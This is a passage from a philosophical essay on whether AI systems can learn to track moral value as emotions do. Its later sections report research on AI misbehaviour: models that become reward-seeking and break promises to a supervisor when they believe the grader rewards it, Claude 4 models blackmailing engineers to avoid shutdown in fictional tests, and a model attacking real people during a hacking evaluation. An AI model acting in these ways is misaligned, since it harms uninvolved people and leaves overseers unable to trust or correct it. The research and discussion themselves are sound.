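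Even if we know a response's history, we may not be able to tell whether it tracks value or a proxy. Frogs snap at flies, and philosophers have long disagreed about what a frog sees the flies as. Ruth Millikan looks at how the rest of the animal uses the visual signal. On her view, the signal means "frog food", because snapping helped the frog's ancestors survive when it brought them food. Others say it means "small, dark, moving thing", because a frog will keep snapping at indigestible pellets.

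Schroeter and colleagues find the second answer better as psychology. They give the example of a child who chooses ice cream over broccoli because it tastes sweet. The link between sweetness and nutrients may explain why the taste for sweetness evolved, but if she were detecting nutrients, she would probably turn down artificially sweetened food. By the same reasoning, the follower's response represents disapproval, or perhaps only frowns, even if an accurate judge trained the follower, because nothing in its behaviour shows sensitivity to anything deeper.

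Ballard has a different objection to Prinz. Disgust seems naturally suited to foul things, whereas a beep could have stood for anything. He imagines a creature that feels revulsion at a magnificent mountain view, yet judges it beautiful and happily takes photographs. The creature behaves just as it should, but its revulsion seems badly mismatched to the view, and Prinz's theory does not explain why. A machine that outputs 0.9 for a cruel act uses a sign as arbitrary as the beep. An arbitrary sign can still be accurate, though, since people use the word "cruel" accurately even though it doesn't resemble cruelty.

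### Carruthers on valence

Emotions, moods and bodily sensations all have a pleasant or unpleasant aspect, which psychologists call *valence*. *On Valence* (Carruthers, 2023) argues that valence represents adaptive value, roughly how good or bad something is for an organism's survival and reproduction. Natural selection has fixed the value of some things directly. For people, these include food when they are hungry, injury, and signs of admiration or disrespect from others in the community. Other things gain value by predicting these. For example, someone who wakes up vomiting after eating a chicken salad may be unable to face chicken for weeks.

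Carruthers argues that valence carries information about adaptive value, because the processes that produce it respond to adaptively good and bad things and to whatever predicts them. He also argues that this information explains why an animal benefits from letting valence guide its choices and learning. On the leading theories of representation, that is enough for valence to represent adaptive value.

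The main rival view is that valence is a command, "more of this!" or "less of this!", directed at the experience itself. Carruthers replies that people find it hard to look away from a gruesome accident, whereas a command to have less of the experience should make them look away. He adds that valence and initiating action depend on largely separate brain networks. If the rival view were right, the follower's response would resemble an order, so it couldn't be false, though it could be unwise.

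If a child takes the follower's place and the acts are her own, other people's disapproval is bad for her in Carruthers's sense. Her bad feeling is accurate when they frown at something innocent she has done, and the absence of a bad feeling may be accurate when everyone tolerates a wrong she has done. Her feelings could therefore represent adaptive value almost perfectly while she scored 65% on wrongness. Carruthers does not claim that valence represents moral value, so this is no objection to his view. He also notes that beliefs can change valence, as when people enjoy a wine more because they expect it to be good. So someone who starts to believe that a tolerated practice is cruel may begin to feel bad about it.

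Machines have no comparable evolutionary history. In a machine that learns from rewards, the reward its designers choose takes the place of food and injury. If Carruthers's reasoning carries over, the machine's internal values represent how much of that reward to expect, and they represent moral value only to the extent that the reward does.

### Whether the response represents anything

Schroeter and colleagues doubt that emotions represent values at all, and ask what the claim that they do would explain. Certain bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the earth's magnetic field and steer them down to the low-oxygen water they need to survive. This mechanism already explains how the bacteria move, without any claim that the magnets represent safety.

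According to the philosopher Tyler Burge, the visual system separates how an object appears from how it is. The image of a plate on the retina changes as someone walks around the table, but the visual system works out a shape that stays the same. Schroeter and colleagues see no clear sign that emotions do anything similar. But they accept that emotions vary reliably with values under many normal conditions, so a person can use her anger as evidence that someone has wronged her, much as a doctor uses a rash as evidence of measles.

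Burge's point suggests testing whether a machine gives the same verdict on the same act when the crowd frowns, cheers or is absent, provided that the crowd makes no moral difference. The disapproval-follower fails this test. We can use a theory of representation to decide whether to call its 350 verdicts mistakes, but the theory won't reduce their number. A learner that passed this test, and similar tests for other signs, would have a good claim to be tracking wrongness, even if philosophers never agreed on whether its response represented anything.

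### Emotions as heuristics

So far the disapproval-follower has compared badly with an imaginary learner that detects wrongness itself, but people may not detect wrongness itself either. *No Need to Get Emotional?* proposes that emotions are *heuristics*, mental shortcuts that answer a hard question by answering an easier one. For example, people often judge how dangerous flying is by how easily they can remember a plane crash. Similarly, someone who feels guilty tends to conclude that she has done wrong, which is much quicker than weighing everything relevant.

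A heuristic that responds to an easily detected property works well as long as that property coincides with the one that matters. On this model, emotions respond to the first property even when they give the right answer, and they tend to fail where the two differ. Guilt seems best suited to cases where a single act by one person visibly harms another. When thousands of people each add a little to pollution that harms strangers far away, most of them feel little or no guilt, though distance hardly excuses the harm. People feel no dread at the slow damage smoking does, and many underestimate it.

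These failures resemble those of the disapproval-follower, who misses some wrong acts. Guilt can also give false alarms. A lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own will probably feel something very like guilt.

The paper argues against the view that emotions are the final authority on questions of value. Defenders of this view accept that a particular emotion can mislead, but they think further emotional responses settle the matter. The paper objects that emotions are most confused or weakest in the hardest cases, when people would most need them to settle the question. In the novel *Sophie's Choice*, a mother must choose which of her two children will be killed, or lose both. No one, including her, can be certain whether she feels guilt or regret afterwards, so her feeling can't establish whether she did wrong. The paper concludes that people have to use reflection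 to monitor and correct their emotions. It also grants that emotions might be right more often than considered judgments, and that Huckleberry Finn's feelings were a better guide than his beliefs.

But reflection often relies on emotions too. Someone who decides that distance doesn't excuse pollution probably begins with her anger at a factory owner who poisons a neighbour's well, and then finds no relevant difference when the victims live far away. No single emotion settles the question, but she still needs emotions as evidence.

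Morag (2017), in *The Tracking Dogma in the Philosophy of Emotion*, is much more pessimistic. Many theorists assume that emotions track features that matter to well-being, such as danger in the case of fear and wrongs in the case of anger. Morag finds too little scientific evidence for this and much common knowledge against it, and concludes that most emotions are insensitive to the circumstances that supposedly elicit them. If that is right, emotions are less reliable than the heuristics model allows, and engineers have less reason to copy them. It's hard to settle the dispute by counting how often emotions are fitting, because people usually judge that partly by consulting their emotions.

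If the heuristics model is correct, people rely on proxies for value just as machines do, so using proxies can't by itself disqualify a machine. This lowers the standard for both, but it doesn't make them equally good at detecting value, because some sets of proxies are much better than others.

Suppose that in the office, visible distress accompanies 50% of wrong acts and 10% of innocent ones, and that distress and disapproval occur independently within each group. A learner that used distress alone would judge 70% of acts correctly. One that condemned an act whenever it noticed distress or disapproval would catch 350 of the 500 wrong acts and clear 405 of the 500 innocent ones, for an accuracy of 75.5%. People draw on many more than two signs, and they can ask questions when the signs conflict. A machine trained on a single kind of label may have no other evidence to check that label against.

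### Three views of moral facts

The example assumed that 500 of the acts in the office were wrong. Philosophers disagree about what would make that true, and what counts as a proxy depends on the answer.

Moral realists hold that some acts are wrong independently of anyone's attitudes. If so, disapproval and all other human emotions are proxies for moral value, and a machine could in principle detect wrongness better than people do. Frank and Klincewicz (2016), in *Metaethics in Context of Engineering Ethical and Moral Systems*, compare such a machine to a microscope. It might pick up effects of moral properties that people overlook, or avoid familiar biases, such as the tendency to care less about each victim as the number of victims grows. But it would be hard to know whether the machine worked, because people could check its verdicts only against their own principles and considered judgments,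 which it was supposed to improve on.

On a second view, moral facts depend on human responses. Prinz (2007), in *The Emotional Construction of Morals*, argues that an act is wrong because people are disposed to have certain emotions towards it. He thinks culture instils these dispositions, so moral facts vary between cultures. Disapproval then seems much more closely tied to wrongness than a mere sign would be, but people can be disposed to disapprove of an act before anyone frowns at it. If the people in the office would be furious about the private emails once they read them, the cheating is wrong although nobody has frowned yet, and the follower still misses it.

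The result changes if their reactions accurately express their settled dispositions. Then the 50 condemned acts are wrong by the office's standards, the 300 tolerated acts are not, and the follower scores 100%. The original score of 65% must have been based on some other group's standards. The same reasoning is hard to accept in other cases. If everyone in Katherine's community shares her outrage at two men kissing, it implies that the kiss is wrong by that community's standards. Prinz accepts that there is no single true morality, but he holds that some moral values are better than others and that moral progress is possible.

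On a third view, people project their attitudes onto a world that contains no moral properties. *[Valence series] 2. Valence & Normativity* illustrates the idea with someone who finds the moon cool. The coolness seems to belong to the moon, but her brain has only learned to give a positive value to thoughts about it. If this view is right, a machine built to detect moral properties would find none. Frank and Klincewicz explain that a machine could still simulate how people form moral judgments, much as a weather model simulates the weather, on any view of moral facts.

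Someone who accepts projection can still object to the disapproval-follower because it fails to condemn the cheating that she condemns. She objects that it doesn't share her attitudes, while a realist would object that it misses a fact. If they sorted the acts in the same way, both would find the same 350 verdicts unacceptable. Only the more radical error theory, which treats all ordinary claims that something is wrong as false, gives a completely different count. On that theory none of the acts is wrong, so all 250 of the follower's accusations are mistaken.

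### The mistaken teacher

The example also assumed accurate feedback. Suppose instead that the feedback was the onlookers' disapproval. The learner that follows disapproval would then score 100% in training, while a learner that detected wrongness perfectly would score 95%. In the 50 cases where the onlookers were mistaken, the feedback would push the better learner towards their mistake, so more training would make it worse at detecting wrongness.

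If three teachers are each right 90% of the time and err independently, their majority verdict is right about 97% of the time. But if all three share a prejudice, the majority verdict will reflect it. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018) recall in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* that Pennsylvania legislators voted 77 to 45 in 1838 to deny black men the vote. A machine that learned right and wrong from that vote would have accurately learned the legislators' prejudice.

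Kim and colleagues call this approach *mimetic*, because the machine imitates what people do, prefer or say. They describe a robotic wheelchair that learned to move through crowds by watching considerate pedestrians. On a crowded New York street, it might have learned to jostle. They argue that the underlying mistake is to infer how people ought to behave from how they do behave. Adding the premise that machines should have our values does not help, because people don't want machines to copy all the values they observe in one another.

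They prefer to *anchor* machines to moral principles. Under one such principle, a person's reasons for acting must still make sense if everyone with those reasons acted the same way. A shoplifter takes a watch because he wants it and can get away with it. If everyone in his position did the same, shops would tighten their security and he could no longer get away with it, so his reasons fail the test. A machine could apply this test without consulting anyone's moral intuitions, though it would still need to know how shops respond to theft.

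The test does not rule out every wrong act. A man who beats his dog for amusement could consistently accept others doing the same for the same reason. Hooker and Kim, who co-wrote the paper, have also formalised principles of respect for autonomy and of maximising utility, and his act would presumably violate the second. But somebody has to choose these principles and decide which one prevails when they conflict. That person can also be mistaken, although others can at least read a written principle and dispute it.

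Sparks, in *Machines and Moral Judgment*, wants machines to question their teachers. A system trained to predict human moral judgments could lock in the views of imperfect people at one time. Satisfying everyone's preferences is not enough either, since at various times most people have preferred to keep others in subservient roles because of their race or sex. Sparks thinks a machine should be able to ask whether any goal is good to pursue, even one that everybody shares. It would have to treat feedback as evidence about what is right, not as the definition of it. One possibility is a machine that always remains somewhat uncertain about its reward, but Sparks admits that nobody yet knows what kind of uncertainty would be needed or how the machine should act on it.

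### Evolution as a teacher

Perhaps the whole species can be mistaken about value, not just individual teachers. Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) starts from the premise that natural selection has deeply influenced what people value. People nearly everywhere think they have reason to protect their own lives, owe more to their own children than to strangers, and should return favours. Creatures that thought the opposite would have run off cliffs and attacked their young, and so left fewer descendants. Chimpanzees also seem drawn to help those who have helped them.

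Street argues that selection acted on basic tendencies to feel that a situation calls for some response, and that culture and reasoning then built on these. She does not claim that anyone inherits a finished moral judgment, and her argument depends on the evolutionary story being roughly right.

The dilemma concerns realists, who believe in evaluative truths independent of all our attitudes. They have to explain how those truths relate to what we evolved to value.

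1. If there is no relation, selection pushed human values in directions that had nothing to do with the truth. It would then be a remarkable coincidence if many of those values were correct.
2. If there is a relation, it must be that our ancestors survived partly because they could grasp evaluative truths. Street thinks this is poor science, because a simpler explanation is available. Parents who felt moved to feed their children had more surviving descendants, whether or not it is true that parents ought to feed their children.

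Reproductive success supplied the feedback that shaped human emotions, and it may have coincided with moral value only some of the time. Caring for one's children serves both. Indifference to distant strangers may not have reduced our ancestors' reproductive success, even if strangers matter just as much as one's children.

Realists have responded to Street's dilemma both by defending tracking and by doing without it. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends the possibility that evolution led people to track moral facts. Critics call this explanation extravagant because it invokes moral facts and its rival does not. Artiga replies that Street's argument grants the realist moral facts from the outset, in order to show that they lead to trouble, so their inclusion can't then count against the tracking explanation. This answers one objection to tracking but doesn't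 show that tracking took place. *Reason monolithism* (2023) argues that T. M. Scanlon's form of realism, which doesn't need a tracking relation, escapes the dilemma as Street states it but faces another version.

A realist could also begin with pain. If pain is bad because of how it feels, people do not need a special faculty to discover its badness, and they can reason from their own case to everyone else's. At least some moral beliefs, such as the belief that cruelty is bad, would then have a source other than what happened to help our ancestors reproduce. Street anticipates this kind of argument and argues against a realist account of pain's badness.

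People who think that moral facts depend on our attitudes don't have to explain why the two happen to match, since evolution helped form the attitudes on which the facts depend. Prinz goes further and denies that natural selection hard-wired moral responses. If culture instilled them, a realist still faces much the same difficulty, because customs can also spread for reasons unrelated to their truth.

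A machine that learns from human verdicts inherits whatever evolution and culture put into them, including any mistakes, even though the machine itself did not evolve. If it learns from something else and comes to disagree with nearly everyone about strangers or animals, a realist can hope that its judgments are more accurate than ours. But nobody could confirm this without relying on the same human judgments that Street's argument calls into question.

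## What trained AI systems have learned from evaluations

Engineers have trained AI systems on human verdicts for years, so experiments can now test premise 4 of the argument for machines, which is that a machine can learn to map cues to moral value about as reliably as people's moral emotions do. Some experiments test a system's verdicts and others test its behavior, and a system can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other.

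### Reward models

The nearest thing to a trained emotion in current AI is probably the reward model. Developers give a language model a request, collect two answers, and ask a person or another AI system which is better. From many such comparisons, a neural network learns to give each answer a score. Training adjusts the scores to fit this formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^−(score A − score B))

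If two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it about 95%.

This is a cue-to-value mapping in which the cues are features of the text, such as an insult or a false claim, and the score is the evaluation. As in the Rescorla-Wagner rule, learning depends on prediction error. Suppose A's score is 1 higher than B's and the judge prefers A. The predicted probability of that choice was 0.73, so the error is 0.27. With a learning rate of 0.2, A's score rises by about 0.05 and B's falls by the same amount. If the judge prefers B instead, the error is 0.73, so A's score falls by about 0.15 and B's rises by the same amount. In practice, training changes the network's weights, so the scores of similar answers change too.

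Something like blocking can also happen. If the kinder answer in each training pair is also the more polite one, and the network already gives politeness a high score, its errors are small, so it learns little about kindness.

A reward model also differs from an emotion. The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. A reward model can therefore rank one cruel answer above another without marking either as bad, whereas anger presents its object as bad outright.

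The gap between two scores also reflects how much the judges agree, rather than how strongly they feel, and people can agree almost completely about something trivial. If 99% of judges prefer the answer with the tidier layout, the formula gives a gap of about 4.6. If only 73% prefer the answer that doesn't mock a disabled person, the gap is about 1.

Emotions also occur while people act, so someone who feels guilty as she reaches for a colleague's purse can still stop. Developers normally use a reward model during training, when its scores teach a language model. When the language model later acts on its own, it has only what it learned from those scores. Even an excellent reward model would not guarantee that the language model had learned what the reward model did.

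### Delphi

An earlier system, Delphi, learned moral verdicts directly. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released it in 2021. It was a language model trained on about 1.7 million moral judgments, largely from crowd workers. A user could type an act and receive a verdict such as "it's wrong". Human raters accepted about 92% of Delphi's verdicts on test cases, compared with about 52% for GPT-3, a much larger model without this training. Delphi could also take some account of context. For example, it approved of helping a friend but not of helping a friend spread fake news.

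Users soon found wordings that produced wrong answers from Delphi. When someone asked about committing genocide "if it makes everybody happy", Delphi rated it acceptable. Presumably, happy results had accompanied acceptable acts so often in the training data that the phrase outweighed the word "genocide".

The team published a journal version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. It describes Delphi as a system for predicting the moral judgments of people in the United States and acknowledges that Delphi has biases and little awareness of other cultures.

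Delphi is evidence that a network can extend ordinary people's verdicts to many short descriptions it has not seen before, which gives premise 4 some support. But whoever typed in "helping a friend spread fake news" had already noticed that the news was fake, so, as in Guarini's experiments, a person had picked out much of what mattered.

### Competence and imitation

The Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* describes a time when AI systems performed so badly that even minimal moral competence seemed out of reach. That changed when developers began training language models to follow instructions. Models now give fluent moral advice, and it has become harder to find out what produces it.

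*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Julia Haas and colleagues, 2026) describes three difficulties. First, a model may imitate moral reasoning without genuine understanding, which the paper calls the *facsimile problem*. Second, moral decisions depend on many considerations, some of them not moral, and their relevance varies with context. Third, people around the world disagree about morality, so it's unclear what standard a globally used model should meet.

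Philosophers have written about Footbridge for decades, so a model that gives the usual verdict with the usual reasons may be repeating what it has read. This is an example of the facsimile problem. Haas and colleagues recommend combining adversarial and confirmatory tests. For instance, a tester might describe a nurse who reads a patient's diary, then add that the patient had asked her to look up a date in it. A model that still objects to the invasion of privacy is probably reacting to the words "reads a patient's diary". A third version could change only the colour of the diary, which should make no difference to the model's answer.

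The paper proposes a programme of testing and does not declare any model competent. An article from the University of Alabama at Birmingham, in which co-author May discusses the paper's purpose, gives the example of relying on a model to allocate organ transplants. The paper argues that proof of competence "is likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale".

Premise 4 does not require genuine understanding. An imitation that gave the right verdict in every new case would have the function and reliability the premise requires. Imitation is a problem for the premise because it is likely to fail in some cases, and a model's answers to well-known dilemmas give little indication of which ones.

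### Models that follow the grader

The imaginary learner that followed onlookers' disapproval now has a real counterpart. Developers train many language models by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's attempts at a task and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that follows the developers' wishes.

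To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues changed the models' beliefs. They generated thousands of fictional memos, news articles and other documents about what different parties prefer in computer code. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader prefers double quotation marks and the company's leadership prefers single ones. A second copy received documents with the preferences reversed. The measure, in its simplest form, is:

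gap = (rate of double quotes when only the grader wants them) − (rate when only the leadership wants them)

A positive gap means the model's preference matches the grader's. The researchers chose styles with no right answer, so a preference for one could not come from knowing that it was better.

The researchers could have stated the grader's preference in the prompt, but a model might have disbelieved it or recognised that it was being tested. They had also tried planting one party's preference at a time. This failed because the models tended to infer that other parties shared it, so a model that used the grader's style might have been trying to please users.

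The researchers then checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified the right party, except with the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four tests.

They then applied the method to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the models sided with the grader more often in the late stages than in the early ones, whichever party the grader was paired with. The balance between the other parties changed comparatively little.

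One experiment used honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it could complete its task only with it. Some copies had learned from the documents that the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty, and others had learned the reverse. The table shows how often the copies broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
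|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model kept a promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so it was evidently able to do so. But its honesty depended heavily on that belief. A second test, in which a model was under pressure to falsify a report, produced a similar pattern.

The grader's verdict is a harder proxy to remove than disapproval, which designers can separate from wrongness by adding suitable cases. No training case can separate the verdict from the feedback, because they are the same thing. Højmark and colleagues similarly warn that a more varied training set may not help, since a model that correctly predicts the grader's verdict will score well on every case.

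Models that had learned to cheat on coding tests were more sensitive to the grader than the original models were. In one model, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. In Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15.

The o3 results have three limitations. On two of the four main coding tests, the increase over training was smaller and the evidence was mixed. The documents may also have favoured one party in some way the researchers didn't notice. Finally, the o3 versions had no safety training, so the results do not establish how a released model would behave.

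Premise 4 is a claim about what is possible, so one bad training run can't refute it. But the run counts against the idea that enough feedback alone will lead a machine to track value. The late model had received more feedback than the early one, but its honesty depended more on its estimate of what the grader wanted.

### Training on examples and on reasons

In fictional test scenarios in 2025, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down, as did models from other companies. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, think the main cause was that the models' safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. What the models learned there did not carry over well enough to the tests, in which they acted on their own and used software tools.

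The researchers tried several ways to close the gap. Their main experiments measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 committed blackmail, sabotaged research, or framed someone for a crime when given an incentive to do so. In the table, a token is a word or part of a word.

| Additional training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| An AI resists a similar temptation | 30 million | 15% |
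| An AI resists and discusses its ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| An AI advises a person who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The second row is the most surprising, because the model was trained on about 10,000 examples of an AI doing the right thing in situations much like the test, and it still misbehaved about two-thirds as often as before. To produce the better examples, the researchers gave the AI that wrote them extra instructions, such as to be transparent and think carefully about uncertainty, then removed these instructions before training. These examples contained the same sort of good behaviour, but the AI in them was more likely to discuss why the alternative was wrong.

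In the advice data, a person faced the dilemma and the AI only talked about it. These situations were less similar to the test, but the data worked as well as the largest set of temptations with about a twenty-eighth of the text. Tracking requires this kind of transfer. The result also suggests that Graff's contrast between labels and richer teaching is important. A learner given only an example of good behaviour has to guess what was good about it, and an explanation rules out many of the guesses.

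However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reasons. In the last step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. Without this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, nearly as high as with no additional training, so advice about ethical dilemmas was not enough by itself. The rewritten answers may have helped because they gave better reasons, recommended better actions, or improved in some other way. Kutasov and colleagues hypothesise that the better reasons helped, but say they don't fully understand why several of their methods work.

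Their work also includes a small test of the reward model from Claude's ordinary training. At one point, they used its scores to choose which examples of resisting temptation to keep. This worked worse than asking a language model whether the AI had resisted. They suspect that the reward model, like Claude itself, was poor at judging appropriate behaviour in such situations. Its scores were apparently good enough for training a chatbot but gave poor guidance about an AI that acts on its own.

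Training on cases like the test can also hide a failure to generalise. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such cases, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. The model trained on advice did best overall on an automated assessment that also covered other kinds of misconduct.

Other training material looked even less like the tests. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about admirable AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In another, the researchers added descriptions of software tools to ordinary chats containing harmful requests. The tools were of no use for those requests, but with them the model's behaviour in the temptation tests improved somewhat faster.

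One finding suggests that some of this sensitivity depends on a morally irrelevant cue, much as the disapproval-follower's verdict depends on the crowd's expressions. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research had a name other than Claude, although the name does not affect how wrong the sabotage is. Kutasov and colleagues think that another name makes the model treat the scenario as the opening of a story and continue it with the behaviour it predicts for a fictional AI.

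Anthropic's researchers have since given a less encouraging account of transfer. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier results, because Kutasov and colleagues found that some kinds of training transferred well to the situations they tested, but say they cannot rule out harmful behaviour in others.

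Lindsey also notes that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without written reasoning. This could make it harder to tell whether the reasons a model gives affect its behaviour. In the study of Sonnet 4, too, "reasons" means the explanations the model gave to users, which might not describe the process that led to its choice.

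Together, these experiments support premise 4 more strongly than Delphi does, because they measure what a model does in situations unlike those in its training. They cover only a few kinds of misconduct, so it is unclear how far the improvement extends. They also cannot show whether a model has learned to detect wrongs or to act like a certain admirable character. The difference may not matter for many purposes, but it would matter when the character's usual behaviour is wrong.

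### Whether helping persists when it becomes costly

By Railton's definition, a morally sensitive system must respond appropriately to what it detects. Some designers have tried to achieve this by adding a moral component to a system that chooses actions. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (Swoboda and Lauwaert, 2024) discusses two methods, an "artificial conscience" and ethical instructions in the prompt. In text-based games, agents with either kind of component behaved more ethically than agents without one. But good behaviour can have causes other than moral sensitivity, in agents as in people.

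*Doing the right thing for the right reason* (Mao, Reinecke and colleagues, 2023) begins with a charity volunteer who may only want to impress a date. If he stops coming once the date works elsewhere, we learn something about his motive. The paper proposes a similar test for machines, based on the idea that people who act for moral reasons are less easily put off when doing so requires greater sacrifices.

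The experiment uses a simple simulated world with two agents, one tall and one short. The tall agent can pick fruit from trees and shrubs, and it can eat anything. The short agent can reach only the shrubs, where it often fails to grasp the fruit, and it can digest only yellow fruit. All fruit looks red to the tall agent. To help, it has to notice which fruit the short agent is trying and failing to pick, then pick that fruit and drop it. A desert of adjustable width separates the yellow fruit from the red. The wider the desert, the more eating time the tall agent loses by crossing it to help.

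The tall agent's reward contains a term for inequality:

reward = own reward − β × max(own recent total − partner's recent total, 0)

If the tall agent is 4 units ahead of its partner, it loses 3 units with a β of 0.75 and only 1 with a β of 0.25. Mao and colleagues trained three tall agents, with β values of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, then tested them on deserts of new widths, including some wider than any in training. As helping required a greater sacrifice, the agent with the highest β consistently gave more help than the middle one, while the agent with the lowest β stopped helping altogether.

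Mao and colleagues say that they "cannot conclude anything yet" about the agents' moral cognition. The first agent may have cared most about its partner, or it might be slow to react to costs of any kind, like the sated rat that goes on pressing the lever. To rule out the second explanation, the researchers would need to show that the helpful agent does respond to costs when nothing moral is at stake. They doubt that their agents would pass this test, because they think the tall agent would probably behave much the same if the short one were absent.

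The experiment also differs from premise 4 in what the agents learn and what the designers supply. The agents learned which cues mean that a partner needs fruit and how to adapt to a new desert. They did not learn that inequality is bad, because their reward formula already included that. Even if they had passed the second test, the result would show only that agents can learn to attach cues to a concern that their designers supply.

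### Knowing that an act is harmful and doing it anyway

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of several AI models. One of them, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, attempted to attack people who had nothing to do with the test. AISI (2026) reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that no real-world harm resulted, but it treats the incident as serious. During the attack, the model referred to its targets as "personas", so it may simply have mistaken them for simulated characters in the exercise.

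In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation by simulating the situation. Models that work on long tasks periodically summarise their progress. The researchers took the summary from just before a key step in the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. They then let one copy of the model continue its task and asked another copy directly about the target and the limits of the test.

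With about four additions, the model began to answer more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the limits. But it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also inserted a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

A factual mistake can't be the whole explanation, since the model acted despite having the same information that led it to the right answer. Six of the seven models in this experiment, including some from OpenAI, often attacked in circumstances where they answered that doing so would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the target was real, they found a clear gap between answers and behaviour in just three models.

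The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. This might be good news, but the model also seemed more aware that it might be in an alignment test, and models with that awareness generally don't attack. If that awareness explains its restraint, Opus 5.5 resembles the o3 model that kept promises when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

Among the runs in which a model attacked, the share containing any explicit written reasoning about real-world harm ranged from 11% to 57%, depending on the model. When Mythos 5 did consider whether its target was real, it often gave bad arguments that it was not. For example, it inferred that the target was an AI because the target's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 types of clearly invalid argument, all of which favoured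 the conclusion that the target was simulated. If the errors were random, some should have favoured the conclusion that it was real. They take this pattern as support for the hypothesis that the model engaged in motivated reasoning, in which the wish to finish the task affects what it concludes.

When asked, the model picked out the relevant fact and classified the act as harmful, which may count as a kind of sensitivity on Formosa's narrower definition. On Railton's definition it was not sensitive, because its response was very inappropriate. For premise 4, then, a high score on a test of moral judgment is not enough, and the mapping must also operate while the system is doing another task.

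It could have failed here in at least two ways. Perhaps the evaluation occurred only when a question called for it, and nothing in the task triggered it. The many runs with no mention of harm fit this explanation, although a model can consider harm without writing it down. Or perhaps the evaluation occurred during the task but carried too little weight against the goal. Some runs fit this explanation better. In one, Mythos 5 observed that a real user was involved, told itself to be careful, and went ahead after deciding that the situation was "presumably staged".

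Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's alignment training may have generalised better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they lacked the detailed information about the training needed to test this. Kutasov and colleagues had found a similar gap between chats and independent action in earlier models.

People can also know that an act is wrong and do it anyway, but an emotion often makes them consider whether it is wrong even when nobody asks them to, as it did for Orwell's narrator. To test whether the models lack such a trigger, researchers could stop a model partway through the task, ask it whether anyone real would be harmed, and let the same copy continue with its answer in view. If it then stopped attacking, the main problem would be that nothing in the task had triggered the evaluation. If it carried on, the evaluation would have too little influence on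 what it does.

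## Whether moral sensitivity requires feeling

Premise 3 of the argument for machines is that a response tracks moral value because of its function and reliability, regardless of its biology or how it feels. In 2010 the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh set out an argument that challenges this premise. If morality depends on emotions, robots seem unable to be moral, because they lack consciousness, mental states and feelings. It is also unclear how anyone could tell that a robot had acquired them. At most, engineers could program robots to follow rules. Coeckelbergh compared such robots to psychopaths and thought they would be dangerous because they would lack full moral agency.

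But he suggested that future robots might learn to appear to have emotions and to be fully moral. He found this less troubling than it sounds, because human morality relies on appearances too. When a man apologises to his sister for missing their father's funeral, for example, she can't observe his guilt directly, so she judges it from his face, his voice and what he does next.

The comparison accurately describes how people judge one another, but the sister cares about her brother's tears mainly as evidence that he is sorry. If she learned that he had rehearsed them, she would trust him less. Skilled manipulators also fake emotion convincingly, so a robot's ability to look sorry would do little to ease Coeckelbergh's own worry about psychopathic robots. It would be more reassuring if the robot kept acting as a sorry person would, in private and even when this hindered its other goals. Such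 a robot would also have much of the function that premise 3 describes.

The inference that a machine without feelings can only follow rules has become weaker since 2010. Delphi and today's language models learned to make moral evaluations from examples, without anyone writing the rules down. They might still resemble psychopaths, depending on what psychopaths lack.

### Psychopathy

People with psychopathy typically have shallow emotions and feel little remorse. If they also cannot tell right from wrong, that would be some evidence that moral sensitivity requires feeling.

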